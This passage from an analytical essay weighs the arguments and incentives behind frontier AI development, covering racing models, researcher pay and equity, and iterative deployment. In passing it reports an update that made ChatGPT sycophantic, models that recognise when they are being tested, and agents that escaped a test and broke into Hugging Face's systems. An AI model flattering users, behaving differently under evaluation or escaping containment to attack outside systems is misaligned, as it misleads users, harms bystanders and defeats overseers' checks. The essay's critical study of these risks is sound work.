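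The NDTV commentary concludes that the decision arguably deserves a more democratic process. A vote would let the people who bear the risk refuse it, though it would not make the technology safer, and voters might accept more risk than the researchers would. A researcher who calculates that the expected benefits outweigh the risks has a good reason to argue publicly that society should take the chance, but her calculation doesn't give her employer the authority to take it on society's behalf.

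### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if every laboratory did such a sum honestly and cared only about the common good, the group would still act too often, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any member can go ahead alone, the project happens as soon as the most optimistic one thinks it worthwhile.

In one model, a project has a true value that nobody knows. Each person's estimate equals that value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead. Suppose the project is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly approve it about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one approves it is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The risk grows even if nobody is reckless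 or biased, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose error is large enough to push their estimate above zero.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence first, or, if they can't, each should ask what the project is probably worth given that everybody else has decided against it. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, two people should each act only if their estimate of the project's value exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1. An AI developer who followed this advice would treat other developers' refusal to build something as evidence that it was dangerous.

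The model assumes that everyone wants the common good, that their errors are independent, and that the project has the same value whoever carries it out. AI developers only partly fit these assumptions. They also want revenue, which makes the problem worse. Because they read the same papers and hire one another's staff, their errors probably overlap, so another laboratory may add less danger than the model implies. But overlapping errors also mean that they could all be wrong together, which would make a consensus to build less reassuring than it looked.

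Developers who say that a careless rival would lead if they stopped think it matters a great deal who builds the system.

The same reasoning applies in reverse when an action needs everyone's cooperation, because any one party can block it. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. If a slowdown needed every leading developer, a single company that thought it unwise could prevent it.

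Conformity has drawbacks too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not clearly support their principle. A rule that restrains the lone enthusiast also restrains the lone dissenter who is right. That objection is more persuasive for projects that others can undo. If a mistaken refusal only delays a good technology but a mistaken launch could end humanity, there is reason to accept more mistaken refusals.

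### Safety research needs the most capable systems

The NDTV commentary summarises another defence of building AI as "you can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it first". It compares AI to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but cannot really test without going to space.

Current safety research gives some support to the argument that researchers need capable models to study. One example comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Neel Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) draws on Anthropic's research into evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The Anthropic researchers found that steering, a simple way of altering a model's internal activity as it runs, was more effective than complicated methods. Their experiment required a model that could recognise a test, and they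 could not have learned from theory alone which method would work best.

Newer models are also harder to audit. "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard," Hubinger wrote, referring to checks on whether a model has the goals its developers intended. He said researchers would need new techniques to keep up, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Yet these examples show that researchers need access to capable models, not that they need to build more capable ones. Laboratories could stop at the present level and spend years studying the systems they have. They could also give more outsiders the means to help. Axios reports that Google DeepMind has released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, so people outside frontier laboratories can do at least some of this work.

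A defender can reply that the systems that matter most don't exist yet. Hubinger himself considers the risk from present models low. He fears superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors. Years spent on today's models might reveal little about a system like that. This reply is right about the limits of present research, but if the critical failures appear only in a system powerful enough to escape control, then building one to study them exposes everyone to the danger the research is meant to prevent.

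The remaining argument supports advancing in small steps, each taken only after researchers understand the last. That would justify a pace set by safety research, but the laboratories do not seem to keep to one. Marks wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down to figure out how to build AI more safely". Fewer researchers would presumably want this if they needed more capable systems as quickly as the companies produce them.

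### Someone less careful would otherwise lead

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but that if a slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe". The Mint opinion column *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* calls this reasoning circular and also quotes Amodei's hope that a pre-eminent Anthropic could "pull the ecosystem along with us". Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, said of his former colleagues that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

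The argument is not circular, but it depends on quantities that nobody has measured. An example with invented numbers shows which ones. Suppose that without the careful laboratory, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If the laboratory enters the race, it has a 30% chance of leading, and if it leads, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Otherwise its rivals lead, at a risk that the extra competition may have increased. Call that risk r. The total risk after entry is

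0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × r = 3% + 0.7r

Entry makes the world safer only if this total is below 20%, which requires r to be below about 24.3%.

| Rivals' risk after the laboratory enters | Total risk | Compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.0% | Safer |
| 22% | 18.4% | Safer |
| 24.3% | 20.0% | About the same |
| 26% | 21.2% | More dangerous |
| 30% | 24.0% | More dangerous |

Although the laboratory in this example is twice as safe as its rivals, its entry still does harm if it raises their risk by more than 4.3 percentage points. The outcome therefore depends on how much entry speeds up the race. A new competitor might publish techniques that others copy, attract investment to the whole field, or frighten rivals into releasing models earlier. It might also lower the rivals' risk, as Amodei hopes, by setting a standard that customers and governments come to expect. If the rivals'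 risk, r, fell to 18%, the total would be 15.6%.

The limit on r also depends on the other numbers. If the laboratory had only a 10% chance of leading, r could rise no higher than 21.1%. If its own risk were 18% instead of 10%, the limit would be 20.9%, leaving almost no room for a faster race to add risk. Good intentions lower a laboratory's own risk only if it knows which precautions would work, and Hubinger gives a reason to worry that it may not. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

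Founders have made this bet repeatedly. Mallaby told Mounk that DeepMind's scientific founders met at a lecture on safety, that Elon Musk and Sam Altman planned OpenAI as a safer alternative to DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. Each group may have been right about its own caution, but each also added a competitor. A founder who compares her company only with existing rivals can easily overlook the companies that will later form in response to it.

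### How competition wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why rivals might take more risk. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster that is equally bad for all the teams.

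How much a team dislikes losing also matters. Armstrong and colleagues call this "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds a successful AI, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs.

Take the case in which nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. By dropping a little safety, a team becomes slightly more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The two effects balance when

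safety = μ / (enmity × number of teams)

or at 1, if the formula gives more than 1. Here μ is the range of ability among teams, and it measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With three teams it is 67%, and with five it is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, but with five teams it is still 60%.

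Better information can increase the danger. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's ability, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that know they are closely matched have more reason to cut corners on safety. More competitors don't always increase the risk. Extra teams add none when skill matters enough. When each team knows only its own ability, an extra team can even reduce the risk, because weak teams take the biggest chances and are less likely to win against more opponents.

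The model relies on strong assumptions. The race has a single finish line, and only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Safety work always slows a team down, although a real company may win customers with a reliable product. No government intervenes, and the teams cannot make a binding agreement. The percentages follow from the model's chosen settings and are not forecasts for any real company.

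The model is still useful for judging the claim that a responsible laboratory should join the race. Its teams take fewer precautions because they are competing, not because of how careful they are by nature, so a team that began with the best intentions would face the same temptation. Anyone who makes the claim has to explain what will keep the laboratory careful when a rival is close behind.

The model also partly supports wanting a careful laboratory in the lead when the teams know one another's ability. The winner's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, so a team that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. But a lead improves safety only if the team gives up some of it to take precautions, which a laboratory that uses each advantage to get further ahead never does.

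According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies overstate how far this is purely a coordination problem, in which everybody would stop if the others did, and that they could stop unilaterally. Marks's explanation partly supports him, because a company that also wants the revenue has a reason to continue even if all its rivals are responsible. By the time Irving spoke, OpenAI had already paused some of its internal training over safety concerns, so a leading company can stop at least some work for a time without an agreement.

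The companies can answer that stopping is easy and the difficulty is what happens next. In the invented example, suppose the laboratory has already entered and raised its rivals' risk to 26%, making the total risk 21.2%. If it left and nothing else changed, the total would rise to 26%, so a laboratory that was wrong to enter could still be right to stay. This assumes that its rivals would carry on as before. If its departure eased the pressure on them or persuaded a government to act, and their risk fell below 21.2%, leaving would be safer.

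Irving's claim is therefore strongest for a company with a large lead, whose rivals could not quickly replace it, and weakest for one with closely matched rivals. Either way, the company should have to give some evidence of how its rivals would respond, because beliefs about rivals can be badly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues recall that the physicist Joseph Rotblat meant to keep quiet about the possibility of an atomic bomb, but told colleagues because he feared a German one, and so helped to start the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

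### My own job makes it safer

A researcher may reject all these arguments for her company and still defend working there. Nanda will stay at Google DeepMind only as long as he believes his work directly reduces the risks. Marks gives a similar reason for doing safety research at Anthropic: "I hope my work will reduce the chance of these extinction-level bad outcomes."

Meeting that condition honestly means checking whether the work helps, and Nanda's team has tried to make that easier to judge. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda et al., 2025) describes how the team gave up an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models and turned to problems that stand directly in the way of AI going well. It chooses those it is unusually well placed to solve and measures progress by experiment. These experiments can show that a technique works on today's models, but not that the world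 is safer because the team works inside a company building more powerful ones.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) doubts that work inside the companies is enough. He wrote that competition pushes all frontier companies to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm, and that he was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. If he is right, a good safety team can improve a model and still not have enough resources or authority to deal with the danger. Its work may even speed up AI development, since a safeguard that makes a model half as dangerous might also persuade managers to release it months earlier or to train a much stronger one.

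People inside also have to use whatever influence they have. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the US military. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, he told Liron Shapira that people known within Google for caring about AI ethics "largely didn't act". This is one man's account of a dispute about weapons and surveillance, but it illustrates a weakness in the case for staying, which is that someone who stays to have influence in a crisis can always decide that the crisis hasn't come yet.

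The best argument for staying is that leaving has drawbacks too. Outside evaluators often depend on the companies for access, as METR did when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents at OpenAI's invitation. Somebody inside has to build the safeguards and notice when they fail. If every worried researcher left, the companies would probably replace them with people who worried less.

That reply suits some jobs much better than others. It is most convincing for a researcher who finds hidden flaws in models and would be hard to replace. Coxon worked on pretraining, the main stage of training, which gives models most of their abilities. Someone in that job could argue that the work will happen anyway, but he warned colleagues against putting their heads down for that reason. If a replacement would do the same work equally well, leaving would achieve little, but the researcher also cannot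 claim that staying makes the company much safer. To make that claim, she would have to show that she is more careful than her replacement would be and that her job gives her the power to act on it.

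## What individual researchers stand to gain and lose

A job at a frontier laboratory can make a researcher rich within a few years, whether or not the arguments for building AI are sound. If the work ends in catastrophe, everyone bears the loss. A researcher's own interests can therefore favour work that would be a bad bet for humanity.

### Pay and shares

OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, at a total cost of £258m, or about £2.3m each, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of the Guardian's report on the same accounts, gives £87m in salaries and £168m in shares, or roughly £790,000 and £1.5m per person. The average cost per person was 58 times what a typical full-time worker in Britain earns, and about double the previous year's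 £1.1m. A few very large awards may have raised the average, and the 110 probably include people who do no research.

OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of roughly 4,000 in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. That was around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI expected these awards to equal 46% of its 2025 revenue, compared with about 6% at a typical technology company before going public.

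Competition for staff explains much of the high pay in frontier AI research. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered senior AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and, in rare cases, up to $1 billion. More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta, and OpenAI responded by giving some research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, a few worth millions. Safety work can also pay very well. OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness job at $555,000 a year plus shares.

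At Anthropic, most of the wealth comes from stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares at a price fixed when she receives the options. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that option holders had $119 billion in paper gains on 30 September 2026. They could buy shares at an average of $2.91, and the company was due to list at $83.

Suppose an engineer received options on 100,000 shares in 2024, exercisable at that year's average price of $1.30. At $83 a share, the options would be worth about $8.2 million before tax. If a safety problem delayed a product and the share price fell by 10%, she would lose $830,000, which she would notice even if nobody threatened her.

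The same shares give her a reason to prevent some accidents, since their price would fall if the company's model caused a scandal. But she can't lose more than the shares are worth, so she would lose the same amount on them from an accident that bankrupts the company as from one that kills a million people.

The number of employees with such fortunes is uncertain. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 598 Anthropic employees other than the founders will hold at least $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former staff each have at least $1 million in vested shares. Both estimates come from models that Reuters could not verify, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* notes that the company's filing does not disclose enough about individual holdings to check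 the estimates.

Staff may sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and a further 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results, so many will depend on the share price for months. Some have already sold part of what they own. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It ran a larger sale in April 2026, worth about $4.66 billion in total, at $25.91 a share, and anyone who sold then missed a threefold rise in the price.

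Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the company's IPO, but they have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The pledges are some evidence against simple greed, but they don't remove the financial incentive, because a founder who wants to give the money to charity also wants the share price to rise.

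### Computing power, prestige and interesting work

Access to leading systems attracts researchers, as does pay. Few organisations can afford to train such a system, so a researcher who wants to study one while it is being trained has only a handful of possible employers. If she leaves for a university, she loses access to the equipment she worked with, though she keeps her skills.

A famous model also makes its builders famous. Meta hired Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and he became chief scientist of Meta AI. A researcher who spends the same years finding reasons to delay a model may have little to show another employer, especially if the evidence is confidential.

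The problem itself also attracts researchers, because someone who believes that AI will transform the world can feel that no other work matters as much. A former employee of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, told the Financial Times that this conviction can produce a very stressful and sometimes toxic working culture.

### Stress, long hours and the price of leaving

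That remark comes from a September 2026 Financial Times report, which Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* summarises. Staff at AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were increasingly suffering from stress and burnout, which they attributed to worry that the systems they worked on could seriously harm society. Several people at AISI had gone on sick leave because of stress. The newspaper's sources blamed an intense schedule of testing unreleased models and fears about how quickly the technology was spreading.

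The pressure may make the technology less safe. Testing depends partly on experienced people who notice dangerous behaviour that automatic checks miss. When those people are ill or resign, the remaining testers have more to do in the same time and may overlook such behaviour.

The account is credible, but it does not show how common burnout is or whether AI researchers suffer more of it than junior doctors or corporate lawyers. The sick leave it describes was at AISI, whose staff test AI companies' models but do not receive shares in those companies. Researchers who build the models may feel less strain or have more reason to put up with it.

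The evidence about working hours is weaker. All Global News' *AI Industry Pace Stresses Researchers*, an unsigned article of uncertain origin, describes OpenAI researchers often working more than six days a week. It also describes Google DeepMind's Gemini team going from 100 to 120 hours a week to fix a serious flaw. A 120-hour week would leave less than seven hours a day for sleep and everything else, so that figure is doubtful even if the long hours are real.

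Researchers who leave can also lose equity. Shares and options usually vest, meaning that employees gradually earn the right to keep them by staying. About $46 billion of the $119 billion in paper gains at Anthropic had not vested, and people who resign generally forfeit their unvested equity. At OpenAI, non-disparagement agreements once put even vested shares at risk.

The effect on future employment is harder to judge. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI as staffed by former employees of OpenAI and Google. Several well-known critics now work at non-profits, so leaving a laboratory need not end a career. But people who spoke out and then struggled to find work are less likely to appear in newspapers. A researcher might also wonder how long her skills will be valuable. In September 2026 Anthropic's models wrote 90% of the contributions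 to its code. The company was still hiring quickly, but anyone who expects AI to replace her soon has an extra reason to earn as much as she can now.

### One in a million

Suppose that one researcher's work adds one in a million to the chance of human extinction. Her own added risk of death is also one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,200

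"Expected" here means the average over possible outcomes. Her contribution has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody, so the average is 8,200 deaths, not counting people who would otherwise have been born later.

Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life makes it possible to compare this with her pay. If she has 45 years left, her remaining life is worth $11.25 million to her at that rate. The table uses the same value for everyone.

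| Whose deaths she counts | Expected deaths | Value of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 0.000001 | $11 |
| Her own and three relatives' | 0.000004 | $45 |
| Those of a city of one million people | 1 | $11.25 million |
| All 8.2 billion people's | 8,200 | $92 billion |

If a researcher cares only about herself, $11 is enough to compensate her for the added risk of death. An average year's stock award at OpenAI is more than 100,000 times that. Caring about her family as well hardly changes this. Fear of death restrains her very little, and would even if she valued her life ten times as much.

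Suppose that 5,000 researchers each add the same amount of risk. Together they add a 0.5% chance of extinction, or 41 million expected deaths. On the same scale, each researcher would value all 5,000 stopping at about $56,000, but stopping alone at only $11. A researcher can therefore sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still keep working, without contradicting herself.

A researcher's self-interest may favour faster progress. If she thinks it adds two in a million to her own chance of surviving a disease, she gains more than she loses, while everyone else faces a danger they did not choose.

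In practice, no researcher could establish that her work adds one in a million to the total risk from AI. Estimates of that risk run from well under 1% to about 50%, a range hundreds of thousands of times wider than the effect she is trying to measure. She would also have to know who would replace her, whether her technique would have appeared a month later anyway, and whether it would make later systems easier to control. Her work might not change the risk at all, or might reduce it. She could not measure the effect by experiment either, because telling a 10% risk from a 10.0001% risk would require observing roughly a trillion histories of the world with her work and a trillion without it.

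We therefore can't use the example to work out what harm a particular researcher does, but it explains why we shouldn't expect the fear of dying to make her cautious on everyone's behalf.

### Who joins and who leaves

Laboratories could become more tolerant of danger without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory starts with 40 alarmed researchers and 60 relaxed ones. If a quarter of the alarmed and a tenth of the relaxed leave each year, the alarmed share of the original staff falls from 40% to about 28% after three years. This selection also happens before hiring, when worried people decide not to apply.

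There is good evidence that some people leave over safety. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left a senior safety post at Anthropic in 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, according to SMARTmania. *Is OpenAI OK?*, an opinionated online essay, claims that careerists have replaced many of the people who made OpenAI successful, and that anyone interested in safety will now hesitate to work there. It gives no figures on the beliefs of those who left or their replacements.

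A few resignations can't have changed a large workforce much by themselves. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four-fifths of its staff arrived during that time. The newcomers' beliefs matter far more than those of the few who quit publicly, but little is known about what the newcomers believe. Anthropic may attract people who fear AI, because of its reputation for caution, as well as people who have hardly thought about the danger, because of its share price. Measuring this selection properly would require asking applicants how dangerous they think AI is, then tracking who takes the job and who stays.

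### Believing what pays

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is welcome. It rarely feels like lying. A researcher may examine an argument for resigning until she finds a flaw, then accept an equally weak argument for staying without checking it.

The usual reasons for building AI depend on numbers nobody has measured, so self-interest can easily influence a researcher's estimates. In the earlier example of a careful laboratory joining a race, its entry made the world safer if its rivals' risk rose to 22%, but not if their risk rose to 26%. If a researcher with $8 million in options settled on 22%, no one could prove she was being unreasonable.

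There is little direct evidence. The UCL survey found that company researchers more often think the public worries too much, as motivated reasoning would predict. But company researchers might also think this because they know more about the technology, or because people who are less worried are more willing to join companies.

Many insiders hold uncomfortable beliefs. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said in an interview that laboratories are racing each other "kind of blindfolded", according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. If money determined what researchers believe, he and others like him would presumably have decided that AI was safe. Money may have more influence on the step from "this is dangerous" to "I should keep doing it". A researcher can be honest about the danger but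 much less careful in checking whether her own job reduces it.

The bias can also work in the other direction. Safety researchers have a motive to believe that the danger is large, because that makes their work important, and someone who gave up a fortune by resigning has a motive to believe that resigning was right.

Anthropic's listing could allow a better test, because a researcher could survey employees before and after they sell their shares. If owning shares affects beliefs, employees who sell most of theirs should become somewhat more willing to say the company ought to slow down. However, the people who sell early may already be the most worried.

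### What laboratories celebrate

According to the Reuters report, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Palisade Research that laboratories celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution. The claim is plausible because everyone can see a successful launch, but someone who asks for a delay cannot point to the accident it prevented and may only look slow.

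A young researcher may choose a project that makes models more capable because people she respects work on one, or keep a doubt to herself because she doesn't want to seem timid. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that before she left in 2024 the organisation was becoming more siloed and it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction. A researcher in that situation could lose influence even if her colleagues still liked her.

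Many of Palisade's interviewees worked on safety, so they may notice slights that others miss. Proof of such slights would require records of promotions and bonuses, which labs do not publish. OpenAI's 2025 bonuses went to research and engineering staff, but those groups can include safety researchers.

There is also evidence that caution does not ruin a person's standing. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatories by 28 July 2026, according to a list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief science officer. The 533 signatories from Anthropic equalled about a tenth of its workforce two months later. In September, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that "for the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast", according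 to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

These senior people earned their status by building AI systems. Expressing caution is probably less risky for them than for a new engineer, whose manager might question her commitment to the project. Nearly a quarter of the statement's signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously. Some may have feared their employers and others may just have wanted to avoid attention online, but they evidently preferred not to attach their names to a view that their own chief scientists had endorsed.

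### Whether AI researchers enjoy risk

Psychologists measure attitudes to risk by offering people choices between certain and uncertain sums of money, or by asking separately about financial, physical and social risks. No published study appears to have done this with the staff of frontier AI laboratories and compared them with similar professionals. The claim that AI researchers are unusually risk-loving by temperament is therefore an inference from what they build and what they say about it.

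Working at a frontier AI laboratory is weak evidence of an appetite for risk, because a cautious person could make the same choice. Joining an established laboratory on a high salary carries little financial risk, and resigning may be the bolder decision. Even a researcher who is careful in the rest of her life might work on a system that she thinks could kill everyone, if she believes the danger would be almost the same without her.

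## Trial and error, and the experiments it suits

Whatever their temperament, AI researchers learn a way of working in which most attempts fail and little is lost when they do. They try a change on a small model, measure the result and keep the change if it helps. Iterative deployment applies the same method to releases.

### From a small test to a public release

Machine learning has little theory that can predict which changes will improve a model. A researcher may suspect that her model would reason better if its training data contained more mathematics, but she can't prove it on paper, so she trains two small models that differ only in their data and gives both the same tests. If the extra mathematics makes no difference, she has lost some computer time and a few days, and she moves on to another idea.

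If an idea helps a small model, a researcher tries it on a larger one. The engineer Calvin French-Owen published *Reflections on OpenAI* on calv.info in 2025, after about a year at the company. It describes a spectrum from experimentation to engineering. Most ideas started as small experiments, and the promising ones went into a bigger training run. Researchers worked on the mix of data as much as on the algorithm. A big run was more like engineering a giant computer network, and staff had to find and fix strange faults along the way.

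Because large training runs are expensive, laboratories try to predict their results from smaller ones. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was accurate, but particular abilities were harder to predict. One test checked whether a model could judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, until GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend. A dangerous ability could appear just as unexpectedly.

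Staff then test the finished model and release it in stages, perhaps to colleagues first, then to outside testers and a small share of customers, and finally to everyone. They watch for complaints and misuse, and patch the model or withdraw it if something goes wrong.

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 went through the whole cycle of trial and error in days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. The automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve the launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, found that it had made the model much more sycophantic, and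 began withdrawing it on 28 April.

### Why the method rewards speed

When nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work, the number of attempts matters a lot. If one idea in ten succeeds, a team that tests two a week finds about ten improvements a year, while one that tests one a week finds about five. The slower team may check its results more carefully, but it would need ideas that succeed twice as often to keep up.

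French-Owen describes a culture that fits this arithmetic. When he arrived at OpenAI and asked about the research plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though OpenAI had one by the time he wrote. Three or four prototypes of Codex, the company's coding agent, were circulating before OpenAI chose to launch one. A few people usually started such a project without asking permission, and others joined if it showed promise. The head of Codex told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". OpenAI had historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out.

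About 17 people built Codex in seven weeks, working until 11 or midnight on most nights. Five of them stayed up until 4 a.m. before the launch to get the software running. Over the next 53 days, Codex generated 630,000 public proposals for changes to code. Yet French-Owen wrote of the models behind such tools that "we're not even clear what the true capabilities of the models are". He didn't mean this as a confession, since people who work this way learn what a system can do partly by letting others use it.

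One weakness of the culture is that researchers prefer interesting problems. French-Owen says problems that people consider boring or already solved probably won't get attention. Checking that last year's safeguard still works is very boring research, even though the model it protects may have changed completely.

He also found more safety work at OpenAI than its critics might expect. Most of it addressed practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Less of it addressed theoretical dangers, such as an AI system that seeks power. Many of the practical risks regularly produce small failures that engineers can learn from. But he also lists biological weapons among the practical risks, and a safety team cannot wait for a few successful attacks to learn how to improve a filter.

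French-Owen helped build a product he was proud of, and he warns that there is no single experience of working at OpenAI. David Robinson, a critic who left the company's safety team in 2026, also noticed how quickly OpenAI works, but he and French-Owen disagree about whether that is a strength. Robinson wrote that the company's recent mistakes were typical because of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

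### The case for releasing early

OpenAI argued in *Our Approach to AI Safety* (2023) that testing cannot reveal every way in which people will use or abuse a model. To illustrate, suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. If 100 testers hold 1,000 conversations each, they have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day.

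Release also gives society time to adapt. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would let people and governments understand the technology, adjust the economy and introduce regulation. For example, a bank that has encountered crude imitations of its customers' voices can stop accepting voice as proof of identity before convincing imitations arrive.

In the same essay, OpenAI said it wanted to deploy less powerful systems early to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. If a company kept its models secret while training stronger ones, the first system outsiders used might be capable of enormous harm, with safeguards that had never faced a real attacker. This argument should appeal even to people very frightened of AI, because it treats early release as practice for a more dangerous system.

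Trial and error helps only if the next system is enough like the last. OpenAI acknowledged this in *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025). It had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, so in 2019 it treated GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, with great caution. It now expected progress to be continuous, so that it could learn from each system how to make the next one safe. But a company may learn little from years of repairing chatbots about an agent that can break into other computers and work for days without supervision.

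The argument also assumes that the alternative to early release is secret development at the same speed. A laboratory could instead release its current model and wait before training a stronger one, which would give society time to adapt without a large, untested jump in capability. Early release makes it harder to pause, because it brings in revenue and attention that help fund the next model.

OpenAI said in a 2023 essay that it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. It did not say how it would recognise such a shift.

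### What makes an experiment bounded

When a chemist tests a new reaction in a fume cupboard, the fumes stay inside and the flask holds too little to do much damage. If the mixture boils over, she sees it at once and can clean it up. She knew about the danger and agreed to it. Her experiment is bounded because any harm would be contained, limited in size, quick to notice and reversible, and everyone exposed to it has either consented or has someone protecting their interests.

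These conditions depend on one another. Suppose a program starts as one copy on one computer and the number of copies doubles every hour. An engineer who notices after ten hours has to deal with about 1,000 copies, and waiting another ten hours raises that to about a million. Ten hours would be an excellent response time for many software faults, but it could be too slow here.

The table applies the five conditions to the stages at which a model might do harm.

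| Stage | Containment | Limit on harm | Quick detection | Reversibility | Consent or protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Good if the computers are truly isolated | Strong for small models, uncertain for capable agents | Good for crashes, poor for hidden goals | Staff can delete the model but can't undo its actions elsewhere | Staff know about it, outsiders do not |
| Internal use | Weaker, because the model works on real company systems | Depends on what the model can access | Depends on how closely staff check its work | Hard if the model has helped build other systems | Staff may agree, outsiders have no say |
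| Release through the company's own servers | Weak, because strangers control the requests | Filters and usage limits help | Good for common faults, poor for concealed misuse | The company can withdraw the model but can't undo the harm | Users accept terms, bystanders do not |
| Release of model weights | None after the first download | Depends almost entirely on what the model can do | Poor, because copies run out of sight | The company can't recall the copies | Bystanders have no say, and the developer can't protect them |

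A small training experiment meets every condition, which is why machine learning could develop a relaxed attitude to failure. That attitude is less suitable for training or testing an agent that can use tools and attack other computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the experiment affected people who had not agreed to take part. Failures are also getting harder to detect, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that Robinson raises this problem too.

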